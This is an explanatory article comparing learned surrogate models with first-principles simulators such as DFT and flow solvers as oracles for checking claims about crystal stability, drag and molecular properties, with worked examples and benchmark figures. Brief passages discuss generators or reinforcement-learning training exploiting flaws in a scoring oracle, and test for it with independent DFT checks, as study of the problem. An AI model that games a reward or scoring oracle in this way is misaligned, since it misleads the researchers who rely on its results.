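# Learned surrogate models and first-principles simulators as oracles for checking scientific claims

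## What a checking oracle does and the two ways to build one

A checking oracle is a computation used to accept or reject a scientific claim, for example that a new crystal is stable, that a car body has low drag or that a molecule dissolves in water. The claim may come from a person or an AI system. The oracle can be either a first-principles simulator or a learned surrogate. A simulator numerically solves physical equations to compute the answer, without training on examples of it. A surrogate is a model, usually a neural network, trained on simulator outputs or measurements to predict the answer directly, often in a small fraction of the time. Either can do the same job in a workflow, and researchers disagree about how far to trust each.

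### One crystal, from structure to verdict

*CatRetriever* (Kim et al., 2026) tested the claim "this new crystal is stable" for Ca₃Cd, a compound of calcium and cadmium. A generative model called MatterGen had produced the structure, and the Materials Project, a large public database of computed crystals, had no entry for it.

A proposed structure is a guess at where the atoms sit, so the check begins with relaxation, in which an optimizer moves the atoms and adjusts the repeating cell until the forces on the atoms nearly vanish. Oh and colleagues computed those forces with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method for energies and forces in molecules and solids. For a given arrangement of atoms, a DFT code solves equations for the electrons repeatedly until the output electron density agrees with the input density. It then calculates the total energy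 and the force on each atom from that density. The optimizer shifts the atoms a little, and the electron calculation starts over. Ca₃Cd went through three rounds of relaxation, a rough one with loose settings and then two full ones.

The relaxed cell holds nine calcium and three cadmium atoms and has a total energy of −22.527 electronvolts (eV). The same kind of calculation gives −2.002 eV per atom for pure calcium and −0.915 eV per atom for pure cadmium. Subtracting the energies of those twelve pure-element atoms from the total and dividing by twelve gives a formation energy of −0.147 eV per atom, so the compound has lower energy than its separate elements.

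Ca₃Cd could still decompose into a mixture of other phases with lower energy. The test is its energy above the hull, which is how far its energy lies above that of the lowest-energy mixture of known competing phases. (The hull is the convex line that joins the lowest points on a plot of formation energy against composition.) *MatLLMSearch* (2025) writes this quantity as E − Σ xᵢEᵢ, where E is the crystal's energy per atom, xᵢ is each competing phase's share of the mixture, and Eᵢ is that phase's energy per atom. For Ca₃Cd, the lowest-energy mixture is pure calcium plus a known compound, Ca₃Cd₂, whose formation energy is −0.273 eV per atom. Cadmium makes up a quarter of the atoms in Ca₃Cd and two fifths in Ca₃Cd₂, so Ca₃Cd₂ must supply 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, of the mixture's atoms. Pure calcium has zero formation energy, so the mixture's formation energy is −0.171 eV per atom. Ca₃Cd is 0.0235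 eV per atom above that, or 23.5 meV (thousandths of an eV).

The last step is to apply a threshold. In the strict sense, a compound is stable only at zero or less, so Ca₃Cd fails, but papers use different cutoffs. *Crystalite* (2026), a paper on a crystal generator, reports results at both 0 and 100 meV per atom and often calls the looser one simply "stable". *Decoratypes* (2025) uses a cutoff of 26 meV per atom, which Ca₃Cd would pass by less than 3. One reason for a looser cutoff is that a strict one would reject many compounds that exist. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) compared published recipes with their own database of computed crystals. They found that 59% of the compounds that chemists had made by solid-state reaction lay on the computed hull, while 92% lay within 50 meV per atom of it.

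The hull also changes over time, because it contains only the phases computed so far and a new compound can displace an old one. In the test set of *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023), about 33,000 crystals lay on or below the Materials Project's hull. Only around 20,000 remained on the hull once these crystals also competed with each other.

A machine-learned interatomic potential (MLIP), or learned potential, replaces DFT as the source of energies and forces in this procedure. It computes them from the elements and positions of the atoms, without solving for the electrons. The optimizer, hull and cutoff can stay the same. In *Crystalite*, for example, a learned potential relaxes each crystal for a fixed 200 steps, a correction places the crystal's energy on the Materials Project's scale, and standard software then computes the distance to the hull. *Let CSP Be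 Your ANCHOR* (2026) uses another potential, MatterSim, and caps relaxation at 100 steps. Most of its generated structures reach the cap before they settle, so the paper treats the resulting number as a way to rank candidates, not as a converged energy above the hull.

Using a learned potential, unlike using DFT alone, requires choosing which energies make up the hull. Matbench Discovery compares each model's energy with a hull built from DFT, according to *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* on its website. If a potential consistently puts the energies of some element's compounds too low, this comparison makes those compounds look too stable. The alternative is to recompute the competing phases with the same potential, so that shared errors partly cancel. *Physics-Guided Crystal Structure Elucidation from Powder X-Ray Diffraction* (2026) does this, then relaxes candidates again with DFT,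 starting from the potential's structures. Checks that combine a learned potential with DFT in this way are common.

Subtraction also makes small errors matter more. *High-throughput Discovery of Magnetic Rare Earth Transition Metal Alloys* (2026) computed energies for the same alloys with the potential and with DFT. The total energies correlated above 0.999, with mean errors of 13 to 43 meV per atom, but the energies above the hull correlated at only 0.40 to 0.65. Total energies differ between compounds by whole electronvolts, while energies above the hull differ by small fractions of one, so an error that is barely noticeable in the total energies can change how compounds rank by energy above the hull.

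### The three pairs

Learned potentials and DFT are one of three pairs of oracles that do comparable work. Developers train a potential by adjusting a network until it reproduces the energies and forces from DFT calculations, and usually the stresses on the cell too. Much of this training data already exists, because every DFT relaxation produces intermediate structures with computed energies and forces. MPtrj, a widely used collection, holds about 1.6 million such structures from 146,000 materials.

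Neural PDE solvers and numerical solvers form another pair. A partial differential equation (PDE) describes how a quantity such as air velocity or temperature varies over space and time. A numerical solver divides the space into small cells and solves an approximate version of the equation on them. A neural PDE solver is a network that maps the equation's inputs to its solution, and the most common kind is the neural operator. In *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) built a training set for such networks at NVIDIA by running the flow solver OpenFOAM on 3,815 problems, with shapes ranging from blobs to cars and aircraft. The network receives the same inputs as the solver, which are the surfaces that bound the flow, the conditions on each surface, and the density and viscosity of the fluid. It learns to predict the time-averaged velocity and pressure at millions of points. A claim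 about drag must specify all those inputs because drag depends on the surroundings as well as the object. In one of the paper's examples, tunnel walls that hold the air still at their surface raise the drag of the same car by 13%.

The remaining pair is property predictors and physics-based calculations. A property predictor estimates a single property of a molecule or crystal from its structure. Pires and colleagues trained one to predict band gaps, which determine what light a semiconductor absorbs. Their training data were gaps calculated with TB-mBJ, a variant of DFT suited to that purpose. The predictor gave 1.63 eV for the compound Sr₂ZnP₂, and their later TB-mBJ calculation gave 1.50 eV. For properties such as solubility or how strongly a drug binds to a protein, developers often train on laboratory measurements instead. Some projects use several surrogates. *Property-Guided Diffusion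 for Inverse Design of Crystalline Materials* (2026) takes hardness and magnetization from property predictors but stability from a learned potential.

### Where the error comes from

When an oracle's answer differs from what happens in nature, the difference can be split into parts. For a surrogate trained on a simulator:

oracle output − nature = (surrogate − simulator) + (simulator − exact solution of its equations) + (exact solution of those equations − nature)

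The equation is true by construction because the quantities in the middle cancel, but it shows which errors each oracle can have. Its three terms are surrogate error, numerical error and modelling error. A surrogate trained on simulator output can have all three, since it learns to reproduce the effects of the simulator's coarse mesh and simplified physics. A simulator has only the last two. The errors can be positive or negative, so they can also cancel, and a surrogate may by luck be closer to nature than the simulator it was trained on.

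| Pair | Surrogate error | Numerical error | Modelling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned potential and DFT | Network misses the DFT energy | Limited precision in describing the electrons, unfinished relaxation | Approximate treatment of how electrons interact; a perfectly ordered crystal at zero temperature |
| Neural PDE solver and numerical solver | Network misses the computed flow | Cells too large, averaging time too short | Simplified turbulence, idealized boundaries |
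| Property predictor and physics-based calculation | Network misses the computed property | Limited precision, too little sampling | Approximate forces or electron interactions |

Sharpe and colleagues measured some of the errors in this chain, expressing each velocity error as a percentage of the incoming flow speed. Refining the solver's mesh by a factor of 1.5 changed the answer by 1.4%, and rerunning the same case on the cluster changed it by 0.007%. Their best network differed from the solver by 8.2% on average on problems like those in its training set. When they held out whole types of enclosure or arrangements of inlets and outlets, the error grew by a factor of 3.8 to 8.4. These figures exclude modelling error because they don't compare any results with measured flows.

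In DFT, modelling error is often the error that matters. DFT gives Sr₂ZnP₂ a band gap of 1.50 eV with TB-mBJ but 0.80 eV with PBE, the most common variant. Modelling error also affects stability claims. Pires and colleagues describe a predicted sulfide, Ba₄ZrS₆, which would push a known compound, Ba₂ZrS₄, off the convex hull. The deciding reaction releases 18 meV per atom, while computed formation energies of sulfides typically differ from measured ones by 83 meV per atom. The comparison is rough because errors for similar compounds partly cancel in a reaction, but the calculation can hardly settle the claim by itself.

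Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, divides a simulator's error into structural, parametric and numerical components but warns that the division is not unique. For instance, a wrong material constant can hide the effect of missing physics, and the data may reveal only their combined effect.

A surrogate trained on measurements has different sources of error. Its predictions can differ from the measured values, and the measured values can differ from the true ones because of problems such as impure samples and differences between laboratories. A simulator's mesh and equations add no error, but there is also no simulator to rerun when a prediction looks odd. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions predictors of this kind trained on physical ground truth, as well as weather models scored against reanalysis.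 Reanalysis blends observations with a weather simulation, so it falls between measurement and simulation.

For this reason, "high fidelity" means little unless the reference is named. Fidelity is closeness to a reference, which can be a particular simulator or an experiment. The paper on property-guided diffusion puts the MatterSim potential within 25 meV per atom of DFT. That figure doesn't measure the potential's error against experiment, which has to be measured separately.

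### Wrong verdicts and hard inputs

Setting a threshold turns an oracle's numerical output into a verdict on a claim. That verdict can be a false accept, which passes a false claim, or a false reject, which fails a true one. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Either error could easily occur with Ca₃Cd, because its 23.5 meV per atom is about the size of the error just quoted for MatterSim and of the tens of meV by which DFT formation energies typically differ from experiment.

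The share of accepted claims that are false depends partly on how many of the tested claims were false. In the test set of Riebesell and colleagues, about 15% of the crystals are stable according to DFT. MACE-MP-0, a potential from 2023, correctly rejected 89% of the unstable crystals, but 42% of those it accepted were unstable. Newer potentials do much better, but for given error rates, the false share still rises as true claims become rarer.

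False rejects are harder to count, because a stable candidate that the screen threw out goes unnoticed unless someone runs DFT on it. The study of rare-earth alloys reports that all five structures on the DFT hull had passed its screen with a learned potential, but the comparison it describes covers only structures that passed the screen.

Average error rates are also reliable only when the inputs are typical. Inputs can be atypical in three ways, which require different tests.

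An out-of-distribution input is unlike the surrogate's training data, whether or not anyone chose it to cause an error. The unfamiliar enclosures in *AeroZoo* are an example. A simulator has no training set, but its equations can still describe an unusual case poorly.

An adversarial input is one that somebody found by searching for a large oracle error. For example, a tester might repeatedly change the inlet speeds in a flow problem by tiny amounts, in whichever direction increases the network's error. The resulting input can look almost identical to a training example.

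Selected inputs arise when someone scores many candidates and keeps the best. A good score can come from a good candidate or from an error in the candidate's favor, so keeping the top scores collects both, even if nobody is looking for errors. Suppose that 1,000 crystals all truly lie 50 meV per atom above the hull, and that the oracle's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 meV per atom. About 23 of the crystals will then score zero or below. These are all false accepts, even though none of the crystals is unusual and the oracle is right on average. The same calculation applies whether the oracle is a network or a simulator.

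Selection is routine in materials work. Oh and colleagues generated 10,000 surfaces and kept the 581 for which a learned potential predicted the right nitrogen binding strength. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) also uses the predicted energy above the hull to steer the generator while it is still building the crystal. It steers with MatterSim and processes the results with a different potential. The three categories can overlap, because a generator that optimizes a score may well produce candidates unlike the oracle's training data, and it may find an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in the oracle or the scoring rule.

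### When a language model calls the oracle

People still make claims that need checking, as they always have. *Assessing the Reliability of Foundational Machine Learning Potentials* (2026) considers using learned potentials to check the Crystallography Open Database, a collection of crystal structures reported by experimenters. But claims now arrive faster and in different numbers than before. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a scientific agent built on a language model, in which a planner breaks up the problem and calls tools such as simulators, and a verifier checks their output before the next step. In *MatLLMSearch*, a language model proposes crystals, and a learned potential called CHGNet evaluates their stability in place of DFT.

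In mathematics, such an agent can hand its work to a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. Pires and colleagues note that materials science has no equivalent, and that verifying stability takes at least a DFT calculation. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, access to their database, a learned potential and their property predictors, and asked it for new solar-cell materials. The agent first tested the potential on known compounds and found that its predictions matched their DFT stability to within about 10 meV per atom. It then recommended Sr₂ZrCu₂S₅, kept a second compound as a backup, and stated that it had not checked anything in that round with DFT. The property predictor had given the recommended compound a band gap of 0.68 eV, well below the range the researchers had asked for. The researchers ran a more computationally demanding calculation, which gave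 0.98 eV, still too small, and the backup turned out to be the better candidate.

An agent may choose its own oracle. In *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a language model had to pick an interatomic potential from a public repository for a simulation of copper. It made 101 model calls to summarize and compare the options, and chose based on the descriptions attached to each potential. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) notes that checks in this field range from approximate to accurate, so a system has to decide how much of its computing budget to spend on each claim. According to Ding and colleagues, there is no standard procedure yet for deciding when an agent should accept a surrogate's answer and when it should run the more computationally demanding calculation.

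## The case for checking with learned surrogates

The number of false claims an oracle catches is the number of claims it checks, times the share that are false, times the probability that it rejects a false one. A surrogate is usually less likely than its simulator to reject a false claim, but it can check a thousand times as many claims. Suppose a project produces 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them false, and has enough computing time to check only 100 with density functional theory (DFT). Even if DFT never erred, checking 100 claims at random would catch only about 10 false ones. A surrogate that checked all 10,000 and recognized 80% of the false ones would catch 800. It would also reject some true claims, so the argument works only if the surrogate agrees with the simulator closely enough that people have time to follow up on the claims it rejects.

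Coverage matters most when a single counterexample refutes the claim. A drug molecule can often pack into several crystal structures, called polymorphs, and a manufacturer wants to know that no other packing is more stable than the one in its tablets. Precise calculations on a few packings do little to support that claim, because a more stable one may be among those nobody calculated. Midgley, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, make this case for CSP-MACE-Å, a learned potential intended to replace DFT in such searches. It runs several orders of magnitude faster than DFT, so a search can cover far more candidates. On 28 compounds from the field's blind prediction tests, it performed nearly as well as the variant of DFT that supplied part of its training data.

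A fast oracle also lets people run checks they would otherwise skip. A crystal can lie on the convex hull and still be unstable, because some small collective shift of its atoms lowers the energy. Calculating the crystal's vibrations reveals such shifts as imaginary frequencies. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Matbench Discovery paper, notes that large screens often skip this check because it takes too much computation with DFT. According to *VibroML* (2026), a toolkit that runs the check with learned potentials, skipping it can let many false positives through.

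The people who argue for checking with learned surrogates work on separate problems, mostly in chemistry and materials science, and disagree about how much to rely on surrogates. Riebesell and colleagues recommend using them as a filter before DFT, whereas Midgley and colleagues want them to replace DFT within one field.

### Matbench Discovery

The best record of how close surrogates have come to DFT is for inorganic crystals, where people want a fast oracle because there are so many candidates to check. *Screening 39 billion protostructures for materials discovery* (2026) enumerates 39 billion candidate arrangements of two or three elements and reports 456,110 crystal structures within 100 meV per atom of stability. At one second per candidate, a single machine would need more than 1,200 years to check all 39 billion.

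Matbench Discovery is a public benchmark and leaderboard that imitates such a search. Its test set began as 257,487 crystals, which an earlier project made by taking known structures, swapping in chemically similar elements and relaxing the results with DFT. Riebesell and colleagues removed crystals that matched one another or those in the Materials Project, and a few with absurd energies. That left 215,488 crystals, which the leaderboard uses for its main scores. Of these, 32,942 are stable relative to the Materials Project's DFT hull.

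Each model receives only the unrelaxed structure and has to predict the energy after relaxation, because in a real search getting the relaxed structure would require running DFT first. Precision is the share of accepted crystals that are stable, and recall is the share of stable crystals that the model accepts. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

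The table compares four potentials from the leaderboard as of late November 2026. For the two from 2026, recall is calculated from the listed precision and F1. The last column is the error (zero is perfect) in predicted thermal conductivity, which depends on the crystal's vibrations.

| Potential | Added | Training structures | Precision | Recall | F1 | Mean energy error (meV/atom) | Conductivity error |
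|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | March 2023 | 1.58 million | 0.514 | 0.758 | 0.613 | 63 | 1.717 |
| eqV2 M | October 2024 | 102 million | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.917 | 20 | 1.771 |
| EquiformerV3+DeNS-MP | April 2026 | 1.58 million | 0.838 | 0.89 | 0.863 | 29 | 0.275 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 113 million | 0.931 | 0.94 | 0.935 | 17 | 0.081 |

CHGNet wrongly accepts roughly 24,000 unstable crystals and misses about 8,000 stable ones. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, the current leader, wrongly accepts about 2,300 and misses about 2,000. If a laboratory ran DFT on every crystal the leader accepted, it would find stable ones 6.1 times as often as by picking at random. The maximum possible is about 6.5 times, because 15% of the crystals are stable.

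Better network designs and training methods account for much of the progress, and more data explains part of it. EquiformerV3+DeNS-MP was trained on the same 1.58 million structures as CHGNet, yet its F1 is 0.25 higher.

The row for eqV2 M shows why the benchmark has to match the claim. The model's F1 score is close to the leader's, but its conductivity error is as bad as CHGNet's. It predicts energies well but is bad at predicting how energy changes with small displacements, so it would be a good oracle for distance to the hull and a poor one for the vibration check. The leaderboard now ranks models by a combined score weighted 50% on F1, 40% on conductivity and 10% on the accuracy of the relaxed geometry.

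Some developers also use the argument for speed to choose among surrogates. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) argue in *ILMlip* that, for a fixed amount of compute, a much faster model that is nearly as accurate accomplishes more than the most accurate one. Their largest potential reaches an F1 of 0.911. A small one reaches 0.788 and runs 920 times faster than the established potential MACE-OMAT-0, but its conductivity error is 0.63.

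All these scores measure agreement with DFT. But the leading model's mean error of 17 meV per atom is well below DFT's typical error against experiment, such as the 83 meV quoted earlier for sulfides. Even if some of DFT's error cancels, replacing DFT with the best potentials may now add less error than DFT already has, at least for ordinary crystals like those in the test set.

### Why a small average error still lets false claims through

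An error changes a verdict only if it shifts the crystal's predicted energy toward the threshold by more than the crystal's distance from it, so small errors matter only for crystals near the hull. Suppose a potential's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a mean absolute error of 17 meV per atom. About 32% of crystals that are truly 10 meV above the hull would then score as stable. That falls to about 14% at 23.5 meV, the distance for Ca₃Cd in the previous section, and to 1% at 50 meV.

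This matters because the test set has more crystals near the threshold than anywhere else. Riebesell and colleagues plot each model's average error against the crystal's true distance from the hull, and call the zone where the error exceeds the distance the "triangle of peril". A model whose error curve leaves that triangle closer to the hull gives fewer wrong verdicts.

A lower average error doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Of two related older models, CGCNN+P has a smaller mean error than CGCNN (113 against 138 meV per atom) but a slightly lower F1 (0.500 against 0.507). Its predictions lie closer to the threshold, where a small error can change the verdict. A dummy model that predicts the average energy distance for every crystal can't distinguish one crystal from another, yet its mean error of 124 meV per atom is also lower than CGCNN's.

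Very large errors are also more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts. For eSEN-30M-OAM, a 2025 potential, Matbench Discovery lists a mean absolute error of 18 meV per atom and a root-mean-square error of 67. If the errors were normally distributed, the root-mean-square error would be about 23. Most of the errors must therefore be small and a few very large, so some false accepts will come from crystals far from the threshold.

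Riebesell and colleagues found that every model in their paper overestimated the number of stable crystals, and that errors were generally larger for crystals far above the hull than for those far below it. They suspect that the training data caused this bias, because the Materials Project contains an unusually high share of stable materials.

The remedy from Riebesell and colleagues is to rank candidates and run DFT on those at the top. For the best model in their main comparison, precision was 77% over all accepted crystals but about 97% among the 10,000 it ranked most stable. DFT then catches the remaining false accepts, so they waste computing time but don't lead to false claims. It can't recover a stable crystal that the filter rejected. Riebesell and colleagues accept such misses because following up a false lead usually sets a discovery project back more than missing one good material.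 Someone checking a particular claim might weigh the two errors differently.

High precision on this benchmark doesn't guarantee high precision on other sources of candidates. *Site-orbit masked twin-branch Transformer for symmetry-constrained crystal generation* (2026) describes a crystal generator and two shortlists of 70 of its structures. DFT found 16 stable crystals on one list and 5 on the other. The paper then used each kind of oracle for a task that suits it, checking stability with DFT and vibrations with a learned potential. All 21 stable crystals passed the vibration check.

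### Replacing DFT for defects in metals

Matbench Discovery covers perfect crystals, but real metals contain defects, such as missing atoms, dislocations (lines along which rows of atoms are misaligned) and boundaries between crystal grains. These defects largely determine how a metal bends and breaks. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT in modeling general defects* that potentials trained across the periodic table can now replace DFT for modeling defects in metals and alloys.

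One study compared 24 models with density functional theory (DFT) on about 54,000 arrangements of atoms. On ten of the datasets, the best models had root-mean-square errors of about 5 meV per atom or less in energy and 70 meV per ångström or less in force. The most accurate models belonged to the eqV2 family. CHGNet's energy errors at grain boundaries ranged from 10 to 37 meV per atom for many transition metals. The universal potentials timed in the study were at least a thousand times faster than DFT.

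Per-atom errors can make an oracle look more accurate on defects than it is, because a defect affects only a few atoms but the error is averaged over all of them. A more direct test is the interaction energy between a defect and a foreign atom dissolved in the metal, which determines whether the atom tends to gather at the defect. Across five alloys, one of the eqV2 models had average errors of 31 to 61 meV relative to DFT.

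The universal model did well on tungsten grain boundaries, although its training data included only 514 structures of pure tungsten, few of them resembling the defects in the test. When Shuang and colleagues trained a specialized tungsten potential on those same structures, it did badly on grain boundaries. The universal model must therefore have learned something from other elements that also holds for tungsten. This supports checking claims with surrogates, since a potential that worked only on close copies of its training data would be of little use for checking new claims.

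Shuang and colleagues' evidence for replacing DFT with learned models is strongest for defects inside a solid. For tungsten clusters with exposed surfaces, energy errors ranged from 19 meV per atom for the best model to 869 for the worst. Their overall ranking excludes that dataset, along with a set of very high-energy magnesium structures and a magnetic alloy. They describe the general replacement of DFT as a goal that "remains substantially unachieved".

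### A learned reward against a physics-based one

The comparisons so far have been between learned potentials and DFT. A low-compute oracle can also be a simplified physics code, and one experiment from September 2026 used a learned surrogate and a simplified code for the same task.

A transition state is the highest point on the lowest-energy route from a reaction's starting materials to its products. The energy surface there is level, like the top of a mountain pass, and it falls along one line and rises in every other direction. Chemists need the transition state to predict how fast a reaction goes, but finding it with DFT takes many calculations. In *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a generator called Trèfle that proposes a transition state in one step. They trained it first on examples from DFT and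 then with reinforcement learning. For each reaction, Trèfle proposes 48 candidates and an oracle scores them. Training then moves the generator toward the candidates that score above the group's average and away from those below it.

The score subtracts points for five faults:

- forces that remain on the atoms
- a number of downhill directions other than one
- atoms that aren't partway between their starting and final positions
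- an implausible energy compared with the two ends of the reaction
- atoms that nearly overlap

Scoring every candidate with DFT would have taken too long, so the team built a benchmark, ReactOracleBench, to choose a faster oracle. Its three tasks all use DFT as the reference. In the first, the oracle orders the structures along 7,965 paths by energy and by force. In the second, it identifies which of 3,550 structures have exactly one downhill direction. In the third, which is closest to what the oracle does during training, it ranks 12,000 of the generator's candidates in groups of eight.

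Li and colleagues tested seven oracles. Five are learned potentials from the MACE and UMA families. The other two, GFN2-xTB and g-xTB, are semiempirical methods, which solve simplified quantum-mechanical equations for the electrons and replace the parts that take the most computation with fitted parameters. They are physics codes, but because of the fitting they don't work purely from first principles.

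Of the seven methods, the semiempirical GFN2-xTB and g-xTB, along with MACE-OMol XL and UMA-s-1.2, offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed. GFN2-xTB was the fastest, but its rankings agreed least with DFT's. UMA-s-1.2 was the best at recognizing a single downhill direction. g-xTB was accurate across the tasks and didn't need a graphics processor.

The team then trained the same generator three times, once each with rewards from g-xTB, MACE-OMol XL and UMA-s-1.2. They tested all three versions with DFT on 200 reactions held out from training. This independent test could show whether a version had learned to exploit its reward oracle.

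| Change from the generator before reward training | Range across the three oracles |
|---|---|
| Energy gap to the known transition state | down 57–58% |
| Remaining force, according to DFT | down 41% |
| Energy correction during DFT refinement | down 55–58% |
| DFT refinement steps | down 33–35% |

The gains were nearly identical, even though the oracles included both a good learned surrogate and a fast physics-based method, and differed in how well they match DFT's rankings. Li and colleagues conclude that one can choose the oracle for accessibility rather than accuracy, and they used g-xTB from then on.

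One likely reason is that training used only comparisons between candidates for the same reaction. If an oracle overestimates all 48 energies by the same amount, their order doesn't change. But the same error could change the verdict on a single claim by moving an energy across a threshold. The result is therefore better evidence about oracles that guide a search than about oracles that accept or reject claims.

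Reward training also improved only what the reward measured. On 85 reaction routes absent from the training data, it raised the share of attempts that led DFT to the intended transition state from 28% to 50%. The share that reached a transition state for the wrong reaction barely changed, from 17.9% to 18.0%, because the oracle's score doesn't trace where a path leads and so couldn't penalize that mistake. Li and colleagues still require DFT refinement and a vibration calculation to confirm each result, though they say reward training reduces the computation these steps need.

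They caution that all three oracles approximate the same electronic structure and so could share a bias, a risk that agreement among them limits but does not remove. The final test also used DFT, so an error that DFT shares with the lower-compute oracles would not have shown up at any stage.

### Checking published crystal structures

The most direct test of the case for surrogates is *The use of machine learning interatomic potentials* (Hušák, Fňukal and Čejka, 2026), which used a surrogate to look for errors in published experiments. The study checked 216,919 crystal structures from the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of about 1.37 million structures that chemists have determined by experiment.

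The method works because a correct structure should sit at an energy minimum, so its atoms should barely move when a computer relaxes it. A misplaced atom or a wrong element creates forces that push atoms away from their reported positions. Researchers introduced this test with DFT about 15 years earlier, but DFT needs hours or days per structure. Hušák and colleagues estimate that using it to check the more than two million entries in the main crystallographic databases would take several years on modern supercomputers. Their potential, a small UMA model, averaged 35.5 seconds per structure on the graphics card that ran most of the calculations. The whole project took the equivalent of 89 days on one such card.

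To choose the potential, they relaxed 20 reliable structures with r2SCAN+MBD, a more accurate variant of DFT than the one used to generate the potential's training data, and then relaxed them again with each candidate. Relaxing with the UMA model moved the atoms by 0.068 ångströms on average, well below the 0.25 ångströms at which specialists start to suspect a structure. DFTB+, a semiempirical method, exceeded 0.25 ångströms on average, so its own errors would have hidden those it was supposed to find. The learned potential clearly did better than the low-compute physics method in this task, though DFTB+ is a different method from the g-xTB that did so well on transition states.

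The study covered a favourable part of the database, because the team left out metals, salts, disordered structures and very large cells, which the potential or their hardware couldn't handle. Among the remaining structures, relaxation changed the pattern of bonds in 1,867 and moved the atoms of another 3,331 by more than 0.25 ångströms. The team examined the 632 worst cases by hand. These had either a changed bond between atoms other than hydrogen or a displacement above 1 ångström.

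| Finding | Structures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem in the published structure | 447 | 71% |
| Error in the database entry | 17 | 3% |
| False alert | 143 | 23% |
| Cause unknown | 25 | 4% |

All of these structures had passed the usual validation. In 331 of the 447 real problems, the published structure lacked hydrogen atoms that the molecule must have. Some structures had silicon atoms labelled as sulfur, and when the team searched the full database for the same arrangement, they found 23 more with a confirmed or highly probable mix-up. In another entry, AFINUC, relaxation moved the atoms by 1.66 ångströms, but by only 0.09 after the team corrected the directions of three hydrogen atoms.

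DFT would have avoided only some of the false alerts. Bonds involving chlorine, bromine or iodine accounted for 104 of the 143. Surrogate error contributed, since some of these bonds are rare in the potential's training data, but so did a crude rule for deciding which atoms are bonded.

The potential also sometimes moved hydrogen atoms to the wrong place. In the structure BAQSUK, it moved one onto a water molecule, although the X-ray data put it elsewhere. PBE-D3, the variant of DFT that produced the training data, also gave the wrong structure, while r2SCAN+MBD moved the atom back. The potential had reproduced an error in PBE-D3, so a check with PBE-D3 itself could have raised the same false alert. Of 100 sampled structures in which only bonds to hydrogen had changed, 40 were false alerts caused by unrealistic hydrogen movements.

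The team expected another set of hydrogen movements, from acid groups to nitrogen atoms, to be false alerts too. They checked the original X-ray data for two of these structures and found that the published versions were wrong. In both, the hydrogen was on the nitrogen, as the surrogate had predicted.

Hušák and colleagues recommend treating an alert as a sign that a structure may contain an error, because the method is not reliable enough to confirm one. They inspected only structures that the potential had flagged, so nobody knows how many wrong structures it missed. For most of these entries, though, the practical alternative was no energy check.

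## The case for checking with first-principles simulators

Most of the evidence for learned surrogates uses a simulator as the reference. Matbench Discovery scores potentials by their agreement with DFT, and Li and colleagues needed DFT to check whether reward training had improved their transition states. People who prefer to check claims with simulators start from this dependence. A simulator needs no training examples, because it solves equations that apply to new crystals or flows as much as to familiar ones. Its users can also measure and reduce its numerical error.

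Ding and colleagues make the matching argument against surrogates in their August 2026 survey of research agents. They rank the checks available to an agent in eight tiers, by how sound each check is and how hard it is to game. Proof assistants are at the top, followed by executable tests, then simulators and physical instruments. A surrogate's confidence in its own answer falls in the bottom band, along with human judgment and the opinions of language models. They write that weather models and learned potentials speed up research but "quietly shift the verification burden" onto held-out data or recomputation from first principles.

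Proponents of checking with first-principles simulators distinguish between a program passing a test and a surrogate reporting high confidence. A passing test shows that the program behaved correctly on that input, and the test runs independently of whatever wrote the program. A surrogate's confidence score is the model's own estimate of its reliability, calibrated on its training data. A high score means that the model was usually right on similar inputs, but the new input may not be similar enough, and a reviewer often can't tell without running the first-principles calculation that the surrogate replaced.

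This argument compares surrogates with executable tests, so only part of it applies to simulators. Ding and colleagues describe an executable check as one that either runs or visibly fails, but a flow solver on too coarse a grid runs to the end and returns a wrong number without warning. They also concede that acceptance by a test or simulator "no longer entails truth", since a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number. A simulator's advantage is that its user can find out how large the numerical error is.

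### Measuring numerical error

As the spacing h between a numerical solver's grid points shrinks, its answer approaches the exact solution of the equations. For many solvers, once the grid is fine enough, the answer follows a simple formula:

f(h) ≈ f* + C·hᵖ

Here f(h) is the computed answer, f* is the exact one, C is a constant that depends on the problem, and p is the order of convergence. The user doesn't know f*, C or p, but can estimate all of them from three runs on different grids.

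Suppose a solver returns a drag coefficient of 1.20 on a coarse grid, 1.05 after the user halves the grid spacing h, and 1.0125 after another halving. The second change, 0.0375, is a quarter of the first, 0.15. For a method with order of convergence p, halving h divides the error by 2ᵖ, so 2ᵖ = 4 and p = 2. The middle grid's error is therefore four times the finest grid's, and the difference between their results is three times the finest grid's error. Dividing 0.0375 by 3 gives a remaining error of 0.0125 and an extrapolated answer of 1.000, a method called Richardson extrapolation.

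| Grid spacing | Result | Change from the previous grid | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1.20 | | 0.20 |
| h/2 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| h/4 | 1.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 |

Running the solver on a fourth grid tests the estimate, which predicts a result of about 1.0031. If the solver returns 1.03 instead, the formula didn't yet apply, perhaps because the grids were too coarse to capture a thin layer of air near a wall.

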